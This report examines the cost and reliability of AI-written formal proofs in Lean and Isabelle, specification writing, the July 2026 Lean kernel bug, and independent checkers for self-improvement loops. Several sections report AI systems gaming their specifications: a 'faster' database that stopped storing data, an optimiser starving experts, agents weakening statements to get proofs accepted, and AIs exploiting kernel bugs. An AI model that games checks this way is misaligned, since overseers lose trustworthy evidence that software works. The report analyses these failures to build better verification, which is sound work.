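AI-written proofs are also longer than necessary. *Lean Census* (2026) found that the median proof in AI-generated libraries has 22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 in human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that removing the intermediate claims would make 40% of the proofs smaller, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

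Wordiness adds little work when an agent writes a proof once, but more when later changes force the agent to reread and repair it. Hariharan and colleagues found it easier to generate the sphere-packing proof than to trim it from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined the accompanying Lean code in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes that around 45% of the papers came with some code, and later gives a count of 290. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. So formal proofs cover the main result of at most about 250 papers, roughly a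 third of the release.

Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. If he is right, formalisation lagged behind discovery for many of these papers, unlike in the Navier–Stokes project, where formalisation took a fifth as long as discovery. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a formal proof would have caught.

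### What carries over to software

The price per theorem is the most useful figure to carry over to software verification. The two finished textbooks cost $11 to $17 per theorem. At that price, the 29,125 seL4 theorems in He and colleagues' dataset would cost about $320,000 to $500,000. The estimate from AxProverBase's price was $370,000. The agreement is encouraging, but none of these prices comes from proofs about an operating system.

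*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) is closer to software, because its proofs concern programming languages. It reports the cost of mechanising two paper proofs, one written by human experts and one by an AI. Each mechanisation took about 2,000 lines and $140 in model fees. The AI-written proof needed more rounds of human review, mostly to make sure that the formal definitions matched the paper.

The methods for organising many agents should also carry over to software projects with thousands of proof goals. In the Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and showed which ones to attempt next. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early, according to Anthropic's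 *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

Many agents can work on a software proof at once because its goals are mostly shallow, while a deep theorem has long chains of results that depend on one another. The eleven days for Fermat may therefore overstate how long a software proof with as many theorems would take.

Formalising mathematics usually starts from a proof that somebody has already written and checked. Software rarely comes with one, so an agent has to find the invariants itself. A mistake in such a central idea can hold up other agents' work. In the combinatorics project, agents wrote two incorrect definitions of one complicated operation. Other agents proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong definitions and got stuck on the rest, and none of them fixed the definitions.

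Mathematical statements also stay the same. Fermat's Last Theorem has not changed since the seventeenth century, and the final proof uses about 97% of the 30,300 theorems the agents proved. Only about half of the goals that engineers stated for seL4 are in its finished proof. The seL4 figure covers many years of revisions, while the Fermat figure covers a single successful run. But a self-improvement loop would be more like seL4, because each change to the code can make earlier proofs obsolete. The loop's developer could use a price per theorem to estimate the cost of one round of proofs, but the total cost would also depend on how often the code changes.

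## Writing and reviewing the specification

The price per theorem doesn't include the work of stating the theorem. That work was a small part of the total when people wrote the proofs. The seL4 team spent about half a person-year on its two specifications and about 11 person-years on the proof. If AI could write that proof in days, the specifications would take more time than the proof. The proof assistant can't reduce that time, because its kernel checks only that a theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file.

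Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, name two questions that this check leaves open: whether the formal model matches the program that will run, and whether the specification matches what people want. Their example is a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that the queue never corrupts memory, that items come out in the order they went in, or that a stalled thread can't block the others, and also whether a request for memory can fail. Each choice leads to a different theorem, and an AI could give a valid proof of the wrong one.

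### The database that stopped storing data

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark's values followed a pattern, so the program kept only a seed, a starting number from which it could recompute each value when needed.

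The requirements omitted the rule that a store must keep the values its users supply, though they had looked thorough. According to *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), which describes the original experiments, the requirements listed the operations every store had to support, such as reading, writing and deleting, and what it had to guarantee after a crash. Each store also had to pass five tests on crashes and half-written values before the researchers measured its speed. Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom ran the experiments, admit that they had not thought of the missing rule.

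They call the difference between what people want and what they write down the requirement gap, and the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones the model gap. The database relied on both gaps. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this program but left the requirement unwritten. A proof covering only the written requirements and the benchmark's predictable values would not have helped. The missing requirement takes one line: a read returns the value most recently written under that key, whatever the value was. The cheating program could not be proved to meet this requirement, because a short seed can't reproduce arbitrary data.

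Krentsel and colleagues also cite a case from AI software. Some language models divide their work among sub-networks called experts, and an optimiser had to spread the load evenly among them. It improved its score by sending no work to some experts, because the objective measured balance but did not require that every expert receive work. Like Heiser's sorting function, which returned 0, 1, 2 for any three numbers, the program met an incomplete specification.

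### The old program as the specification

A behaviour-preserving optimisation avoids most of this difficulty. If the theorem is that the new database answers every sequence of requests exactly as the old one did, the cheating database fails as soon as a user saves an unpredictable value. The specification does not need to state separately that a database must store data, because the old database already does so. The theorem also covers the old program's other behaviour, including what its designers never wrote down.

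The statement is also short, and only the old program and the set of permitted inputs change from one optimisation to the next. The set of inputs still needs care, because if the agent that proposes a change can also narrow the set, it can leave out the inputs on which its version fails.

If the specification requires a new program to give the same answers as the old one, the new program inherits the old one's bugs. Suppose the summing routine in service overflows at n = 4,294,967,296. A faster version must then overflow in the same way, and the gate would reject a corrected version because its answer differs from the old one. To let the correction through, somebody has to write a specification that doesn't refer to the old program, such as one that requires the routine to return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

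The theorem also covers only what its author counts as output. Krentsel and colleagues use a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers to show how narrow a complete specification can be. The circuit must return (x + y) mod 256 for only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both the requirement and the conditions can be stated completely. But that statement doesn't cover how long the circuit takes, how much power it draws or whether it works when hot, each of which needs its own statement and its own model of the hardware.

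For AI software, the most important omissions are these:

- **Rounding.** A faster GPU kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so its last digits change. The theorem then needs an error bound ε, and somebody has to decide how large ε can be without harming the models that use the kernel.
- **Memory.** lean-zip's theorem puts no limit on memory, and the library used more of it than its rivals. Krentsel and colleagues describe a GPU program that passes every check and then fails after a driver update reduces the memory available to it.
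- **Timing.** If the time a program takes can reveal secret data, equal outputs are not enough, and the specification has to restrict what the timing may depend on.

A developer can measure memory use and average speed instead of proving anything about them, because a bad result usually costs money but does not corrupt data. The developer does need to state requirements for rounding and timing leaks in advance, but can write each requirement once and reuse it for every later optimisation of the same kind.

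### Producing specifications in bulk

Fuzz tests, like those that Anthropic and Theorem used for their no-crash proofs, are a convenient source of ready-made specifications. For a compression library, one might look like this:

```
test(data):
    packed = compress(data)
    assert decompress(packed) = data
```

Turning it into a theorem takes three steps.

1. Keep the test program as it is.
2. Replace the fuzzer's sample inputs with a variable that stands for every string below some length.
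3. State that the test, running on a formal model of the processor, always exits normally.

A failed assertion counts as an abnormal exit, so the theorem automatically includes whatever the test's author thought worth checking.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, a project from February 2026, generalises the idea. People define what "correct" means for a whole class of tasks, and a program called a task-level specification generator then writes the theorem for each task. In *lf-lean*, the generator was rocq-dove, and the tasks were to translate the 1,276 definitions and theorem statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and formal proof, from Rocq into Lean.

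1. It reads a piece of Rocq code and derives the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent translates the code into Lean.
3. An existing tool imports the Lean version back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the original and the re-imported version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions. If any check fails, the agent tries again.

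The human work was to define "equivalent". Theorem Labs required the parts of two statements to correspond, because the usual definition of equivalence for data types is too weak for theorems. It requires only that each value of one type can be converted to a value of the other and back, which makes all true statements equivalent, so "1 = 1" would count as a translation of "my compiler is correct". The grader also has to stop an agent from filling in details that the source leaves open. If the source merely assumes that real numbers exist, an agent could define them as an empty set, derive a contradiction and prove anything.

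The agents translated and verified 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97%) without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and the remaining 33 depended on them. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. More than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, so the agents worked on one statement at a time and relied on the parts they had already verified. Models never succeeded when they attempted a statement together with more than nine of the statements it depended on.

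Theorem Labs reports that this was over 350 times faster than verification by hand. The comparison is between the 15 hours and an estimate, because nobody timed people doing the whole job. From published figures for projects such as seL4 and CompCert, Theorem Labs calculated that teams verify a median of 2,558 lines of program per person-year. At that rate, the textbook's statements, which fill about 6,000 lines, would take about 2.3 person-years. Theorem Labs uses 2.5, or about 5,000 working hours. That is about 330 times the 15 hours, so the published ratio implies a slightly longer working year.

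The report attributes the 2.5 person-years to writing 215,000 lines of proof, but the rate of 2,558 lines a year applies to lines of program. At that rate, the proofs would take 84 years. At the seL4 team's rate of 14,000 to 18,000 lines of proof a year, they would take 12 to 15 years, although people would probably have found much shorter proofs. The 15 hours also leave out the work of building rocq-dove and the software that ran the agents, so the ratio measures only human effort on this one textbook, with the generator already built.

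People did not have to write any specifications one by one, which matters more for a verification-gated loop than the 350-fold figure. Theorem Labs expects the method to extend to optimisation, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and running code on many processors. For optimisation, the generator would insert the old program into the standard equivalence theorem. People would still have to define what counts as an output, but only once for each kind of change.

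### How often AI-written statements are wrong

New features and bug fixes have no old program to copy, so somebody has to write a new specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) tested how well AI does this. AI agents wrote specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, using Verus, the SMT-based verifier for Rust. A simpler problem from the paper shows what can go wrong. A program receives a sorted list and a number, and it must return the number's first position in the list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

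| Mistake in the specification | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Requires each entry to be larger than the last | Excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| Doesn't require the list to be sorted | Allows 3, 2, 3 | A correct program may fail to verify |
| Forgets the answer −1 | Rejects the right answer when 24 is absent | A correct program fails to verify |
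| Accepts any position that holds the number | Accepts position 3 for 20, although the first is 1 | A wrong program can pass |

The two mistakes that leave correct programs unverified cause the loop to discard good changes, but repeated proof failures make these mistakes noticeable. The other two make the proof easier, so nothing in the loop reveals them.

To find both kinds of mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete cases. They ran it on an average of more than 200 cases per problem, taken from the contest's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's solutions. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Newer models probably do better, but these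 were among the strongest available in early 2026.

Many of the failures came from specifications that accepted too much. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid case for 76.6% of the problems, but for nearly 19% of the problems they also accepted something invalid. Difficulty with the underlying problem explains few of its errors. When asked for an ordinary Python program, the model solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

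Other measurements show that a verifier or proof assistant accepting a statement's syntax is weak evidence that the statement is correct. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an AI agent on graduate-level mathematics in Lean, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applied automatic checks to Lean statements of research problems in theoretical computer science. Tolmach and Klaus report results from SysMoBench, in which models wrote TLA+ specifications of real distributed systems.

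| Measurement | Well-formed | Faithful to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, 581 Verus specifications | – | 77.8% (best model) |
| *Beyond Compilation*, graduate-level Lean statements | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| SysMoBench, reported by Tolmach and Klaus | nearly 100% | conformance score of about 46% |
| *TCSAlgBench*, 398 Lean statements | – | 55.5% passed the automatic checks |

In *Beyond Compilation*, about a third of the statements that Lean accepted were unfaithful. Giving the agent more tools can increase their number, because an agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear may change the meaning. A similar failure occurred in SysMoBench when Claude, asked to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm from a published paper. The description passed every check on its form but had little to do with etcd's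 code.

A formal statement can also be true only because its assumptions are impossible. *FaithformBench* (2026) tested for this by inserting errors into correct steps of mathematical reasoning and asking AI systems to translate the result into Lean. One altered step reads "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", although the right answer is 45. Tolmach and Klaus recount that a system called Kimina translated it faithfully except that it declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. All four systems specially trained for such translation often produced translations that hid errors like this, and general-purpose models did this much less often.

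People's mistakes also tend to disappear in translation. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged that it misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. It often corrected small mistakes, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, without being asked. In a software specification, such corrections may be welcome if the system reports them. If it doesn't, it can remove a contradiction in the requirements before anyone has decided how to resolve it.

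### Catching wrong statements

Asking an AI to review a specification is easy but unreliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in AI-written tests. Models that were good at judging whether a program was correct wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, often because the models had invented requirements. Chen and colleagues also explain that omissions are harder to find than additions because a reviewer can question a condition on the page but has to think of a missing one independently.

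Concrete cases work better, and each type of case catches a different mistake:

- A known correct program or answer exposes a specification that demands too much. Chen and colleagues found that discarding any AI-written checker that rejects one known correct solution helps.
- Wrong answers expose a specification that demands too little. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) used ten of them for each of 164 programming tasks.
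- An example that satisfies all the assumptions shows that the statement isn't empty. The search for a whole number x with 3ˣ = 5 would have failed at once.
- A comparison with the original request shows whether an agent changed the statement to get its proof accepted. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) checked each output for this, including whether the model had weakened the conditions it was given.

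In a test, a specification can appear to reject a wrong answer when it has actually excluded the input. *VerusEval* (2026) therefore counts a rejection only if the specification accepts the input as valid.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend checking a hand-made or AI-written formal model of a program by running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They prefer a mechanical translator to an AI one because correcting a rule in the mechanical translator corrects every translation that uses the rule. Writing the program in the proof assistant's own language, as lean-zip's developers did, removes the need for a separate model.

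All of these checks depend on examples that somebody knows to be right or wrong. Codeforces had years' worth of such examples, but a company writing a new scheduler for its data centres has few, so people have to judge many of the cases themselves.

### How long a person needs to review one

Neither these studies nor Theorem Labs measured how long a person takes to review a specification. The time probably varies widely between specifications. The one-line theorem about lean-zip takes seconds to read, although understanding what it leaves out takes longer. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines.

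As a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes per statement. Reviewing lf-lean's 1,276 statements one by one would have taken 638 hours, or about 16 working weeks, compared with the 15 hours that people spent on the hard cases. A loop that proposed 20 new specifications a day would need ten hours of review a day, more than one full-time reviewer could do. If 18 of the 20 were optimisations covered by a generator, reviewing the other two would take one hour.

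Tools can shorten the review by showing people only what they need to judge. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) shows each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the sentence in the research paper it came from, and marks those the paper never states. The paper's author can then confirm the theorem without reading any proofs, which in one project ran to about 26,000 lines of Lean. For software, Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, similarly recommends that an AI that turns instructions into rules list the assumptions it added, the requirements it changed and the ambiguities it left open, so that experts can spend their time on those.

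The reviewer has to read the formal statement, not an informal description of it. A manager who approves a design document has not approved the theorem that an AI derived from it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5. Such differences don't weaken the final theorem, which Lean checked, but they mean that the Lean proof doesn't confirm the written argument.

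### Whether AI can take over the specification too

Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions, and that AI is unlikely to get these right on its own without a trusted foundation such as a formal definition of the programming language. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, but Lorica reports that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects a similar shift, with engineers spending more of their effort on stating what software should do and checking that the statement matches what people want.

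Some developers already use AI to write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove them in Lean, with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in the software that flies a drone. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise a software kit for building agents, and a few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes.

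Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs are real but reject the conclusion that the code is now known to be correct. Finding bugs is a lenient test of a specification, because people discard its false alarms after running the program and seeing nothing wrong, and they don't notice the bugs it misses. The drone result therefore shows that some of the AI's specifications were useful, but not what share of the 1,200 theorems were complete.

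If AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications could improve too. A reader commenting on Cook's post notes that it is still difficult to know whether one has written down the right thing, but much easier to revise the statement and try again. The seL4 team revised its specifications in this way hundreds of times during the proof. With AI writing the proofs, a team could go through such a cycle in days. But trying to prove a theorem mostly exposes statements that are false or contradictory. The proof can still succeed if the specification merely leaves something out, as the one for the database did.

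How much AI review helps depends largely on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes as the AI author. If each reviewer misses 26% of wrong specifications, as GPT-5.3 Codex did, two independent reviews would miss about 7% and three about 2%. But reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements may all miss the same omission, and further reviews then add little. Krentsel and colleagues make this argument and conclude that people with the authority to decide what the software is for will remain the scarce resource. They expect better AI to make the remaining gaps rarer and harder to find, but not to remove them.

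They also suggest ways to use less of those people's time. People can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule behind it, so an AI auditor could search for the strangest program that still meets the specification and show it to somebody. The Berkeley researchers had not thought to write that a database must store data, but any of them would have taken only seconds to reject one that didn't, once they saw how it worked.

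## Checking proofs and trusting the checker

Once people have agreed on a specification and an AI has written the proof, a computer still has to check the proof. A verification-gated loop has to run this check for every change, even if writing proofs takes almost no effort. The loop also depends on the checker being right, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a proof of a false theorem.

### How long a check takes

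Compiling a Lean proof reruns its tactics, and then the kernel checks the proof they produce. Rechecking runs only a kernel on that finished proof, which takes much less computation.

Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has about 2.5 million lines. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 33.7 minutes of processor time for the official kernel to recheck the library, and 63 seconds for the fastest alternative, nano-lean. The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each checker executes, so they don't include any speedup from using several processors. At five cents per processor-hour, roughly what cloud providers charge, the slower check costs about three cents.

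According to The Next Web, Buzzard found that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13.4 million lines and took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. It has only about five times as many lines as Mathlib, so each line took three to four times as long on average. Buzzard writes on Xena that his own computer ran out of memory, and that Anthropic then gave him access to the 96-core machine, which had 500 GB of memory.

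If rechecking time grew in the same proportion, the official kernel would need about 11 hours of processor time for the Fermat proof and nano-lean about 21 minutes. Running other kernels on proofs of this size is still difficult. Lean's tools first export the whole development to a file, and Mathlib's export alone is 5.9 GB. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this approach does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

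The seL4 Foundation's description of its proofs gives no rebuild time. Lean's figures are a poor substitute because Isabelle does not normally store finished proofs, so it has to rerun the tactics, including any searches they perform, to recheck seL4's million lines of proof.

Long machine-written proofs make every change slower to check. Lean's official kernel checks about 1,200 lines a second on average on Mathlib, so a 5,000-line proof would take about four seconds. Claude's no-crash proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point, so checking one would take about ten minutes at the same speed. Since a small edit can change much of the compiled program, the loop might have to repeat most of that check for each new version.

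### Checking only what changed

Ullrich (2024) explains in *Are We Fast Yet* that Lean's developers treat a full rebuild as the worst case and an incremental build as the common one. An incremental build checks the changed file and the files that depend on it. A build system that tracks only whole files can't distinguish a change to a lemma's statement from a change to its proof alone, so it may rebuild everything that imports the changed file.

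The layout of the Fermat proof avoids much of this work. Ullrich (2026) counts 60,475 files on top of Mathlib's 8,312. Their median length is 63 lines, compared with 186 in Mathlib. The agents' platform gave each major theorem its own file and kept proofs separate from statements. Other proofs then depend only on the theorem's statement, so an agent can repair one proof without having to recheck the rest.

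This layout also helps a developer use many processors. Suppose a full check takes 60 hours of processor time, and the longest chain of files that must be checked in order takes two hours. Thirty processors could finish in two hours at best, and adding more would not help. Separating statements from proofs shortens such chains, because a proof can be checked before the proofs of the lemmas it uses. However, Lean has to load a file's imports before checking it, and repeating this for tens of thousands of small files may be one reason the Fermat proof compiles so slowly per line.

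### Translation and hardware

In an interview that Lorica (2026) published as *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura says that to trust a result proved in Lean, one needs to trust only the kernel. For a theorem about running software, one also needs to trust the specification, the translation from program to logic and the model of the hardware.

A proof about source code relies on a formal model of the programming language and on the compiler. Even a program written in Lean depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code that handles tasks such as memory management. The second bug that fuzzing exposed in lean-zip was in the runtime. According to *Who watches the watchers*, a 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime write past the end of a buffer, and every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had the flaw.

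Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler, but they need an accurate model of the processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean model of x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The team began in mid-September and published its first proof of a complete program six weeks later, using AI models and expert guidance. Leip counts the checker and the processor model as one-time work that many later proofs can reuse.

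But the work must be done again when the hardware changes. The first x86 theorem assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine, because a standard C library chooses different code for different processors. That library's routine for comparing two strings used 316 instructions, while a simpler library's RISC-V version has 14. The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it and that the operating system grants its requests for memory.

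### The Lean kernel bug

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a kernel bug and used the bug to write a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), and released the patched version the same day (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026).

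In Lean, proving a statement means building an object of a matching type, so the kernel's main job is to check types. The bug affected nested data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. To handle the inner list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the argument supplied for it. The exploit supplied an expression of the wrong type for that parameter.

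Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean checks the same argument first. But a Lean program can send definitions directly to the kernel, as the exploit did. De Moura argues that restricting such programs would not help, since an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself.

Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the bug affected every version of Lean 4 before the fix. The first stable release came out in September 2023, so the bug had been there for almost three years. Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with a patched kernel. De Moura's postmortem lists new tests and further fixes but no rechecked proofs. Since then, a patched official kernel and more than 20 other checkers, some of them variants of each other,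 have accepted all of Mathlib, according to the Lean Kernel Arena.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon used an AI that specialises in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in the kernel, and the Lean developers fixed those it found. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug in how its runtime cuts up text, not a bug in the kernel. Ilunga's team found the bug while reviewing code with GPT-5.6.

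### Independent kernels

Lean stores a finished proof as data, so any program that implements the same rules can check it. The best-known independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A version of nanoda that was a week out of date also accepted Kumar's disproof, because of an unrelated bug. It checked the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but it did not verify a type name in expressions that extract a field from a record, and the disproof contained such an expression in that parameter. Bailey's project had fixed the bug a week before Gopinathan's report.

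Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He would rather make kernels smaller. In Isabelle, data types and recursive functions are built outside the kernel from a few basic rules, so a mistake in those parts can't make a false theorem pass. Lean's kernel handles nested types itself, and the bug was in that part.

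De Moura draws a different lesson. Fooling both checkers took two distinct bugs, and nanoda caught all the other kernel mistakes that OpenAI's AI found. This is good evidence for using a second checker, although a deliberate search uncovered those mistakes, not a false proof that somebody had relied on.

A second kernel helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, follows the official code closely and had the same bug. Work on proving it correct had already exposed an earlier soundness bug, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024), but the proof had not yet reached the part that covers such data types.

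By October, Lean's developers had a kernel, con-leche, with a complete proof of soundness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of "False" unless set theory is inconsistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust. A further proof shows that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

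| Kernel | Processor time for Mathlib | How it differs from the official kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 33.7 minutes | – |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | Port to Lean, with a correctness proof under way |
| con-leche | 17.0 minutes | Written in Lean and proved consistent |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | Independent Rust program |
| con-ron | 9.6 minutes | Rust translation of con-leche |

Since version 4.35, Lean has included all of these kernels, a command that runs them one after another, and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. Running the command on Mathlib would take about two and a half hours of processor time and cost about 13 cents. On eight threads, con-leche takes about 100 seconds.

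Adding checkers does not automatically make a gate safer. The Lean Kernel Arena runs 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs, and nine of them accepted at least one. One of the fastest, rpylean, accepted four. A gate should therefore accept a proof only if every checker does.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing that somebody has checked an AI-written theorem in Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them in order.

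1. Does the formal statement match the claim? Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
2. Does the code compile? He runs it in an isolated environment, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files.
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms, without assuming the theorem itself?
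4. Does a second kernel accept it?

A program can answer the last three questions, but somebody has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. To confirm one AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions.

The answers can also change over time. The operators of Artificial Wasteland asked these questions about the 26 Lean files behind their website. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and thirteen claims on the website went further than the files proved. A loop that updates its proof assistant to get a security fix may therefore also have to repair some of its proofs.

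### What proofs have prevented in practice

The clearest evidence that proofs prevent errors comes from tests of C compilers. Csmith generates random C programs, and its developers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a verified compiler, and found no errors in its middle part, where most optimisation happens. They found errors in that part of every other compiler they tested. The seL4 Foundation quotes this result from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

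CompCert's proof left out the first stage, which reads and simplifies the C source, and the last stages, which turn assembly code into an executable file. The testers found errors in the unverified first stage, and CompCert's developers fixed them.

seL4's record is similar. While its verified code has stayed free of functional defects, its developers have found small ones in every kind of unverified code, including start-up code and assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. In both projects the proofs did what they promised, and the errors came from the parts of the system that the proofs left out.

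### Checker errors in a self-improvement loop

A checker bug is more dangerous in a self-improvement loop than in most projects, because the loop searches for whatever the checker will accept. If the kernel has a bug, an AI that tries enough proofs may find it without anyone intending it to. Brossard reports that when the Collatz disproof appeared, de Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

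The loop also builds on what it has accepted. Suppose each version comes with a proof that it behaves like the previous one, and version 40 is wrong but passes because of a kernel bug. Every later version can then have a valid proof that it behaves like the wrong program. A false lemma in a shared library could do even more damage, because agents could use it to prove anything without making a mistake in their own steps.

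Rechecking old proofs after each kernel fix would expose such errors. The processor time needed depends on what each version is proved against. If every version is proved directly against a fixed specification, only the current version's proof matters, and rechecking it might take ten minutes. If each version is proved only against the previous one, the whole chain has to be rechecked. For 10,000 versions at ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours of processor time, or about $83. A hundred processors could finish it in 17 hours.

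Rechecking on a fixed schedule costs more because the chain keeps growing. Checking the whole chain after every 100 changes would take about 84,000 processor-hours over the same 10,000 versions and cost about $4,200. The loop could avoid most of this cost by occasionally proving the current version directly against the original specification, after which the earlier links would not need rechecking.

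Rechecking proofs takes little computing compared with the work of undoing a mistake. If a recheck shows that an earlier version was wrong, the self-improvement loop has to repair that version and prove the later ones again. It may also have to retrain any AI model it trained with the faulty software.

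## Calculating whether proof sets the pace

Proof slows a verification-gated loop if it lengthens the time between one adopted change and the next, or if the loop runs out of money or reviewers. Whether either happens depends on how long the other steps take, so the estimate has to cover a full turn of the loop.

### The time one turn takes

Let D be the time to design a change, P the time to prove that it meets the specification, R the time people spend reviewing the specification, and C the time to check the finished proof. E is the time for experiments, including any training run, and for putting the change into service. A loop that relies on tests takes D + E per turn. If a verification-gated loop does everything in sequence, each turn becomes longer by a factor of

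1 + (P + R + C) / (D + E)

If design takes a day, the experiment takes a week, and proof, review and checking together take another day, the proof work makes each turn 1 + 1/8, or 1.125, times as long. If design takes ten minutes and the experiment is a 20-minute benchmark, the same day of proof work makes each turn 49 times as long.

The loop can also run the proof and the experiment at the same time. A turn then takes

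D + max(E, P + R + C)

and a week-long experiment completely hides a day of proof. The drawback is that the loop pays for proofs of changes that the experiment goes on to reject. This arrangement therefore suits slow experiments and cheap proofs, while a loop with quick benchmarks does better to run the benchmark first.

A delay also matters less when changes don't depend on each other. If twenty unrelated routines are waiting for proofs, each goes into service a day late, but the number of improvements per week stays the same. An agent can also design the next change on top of an unproved one and discard both if the proof fails. That doesn't work when the change is to the program doing the designing, because the gate keeps the improved program out of service until its proof is complete.

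The loop also has to afford its proofs. If it adopts n changes a week, each proof costs c, and the weekly budget is B, then

n · c ≤ B

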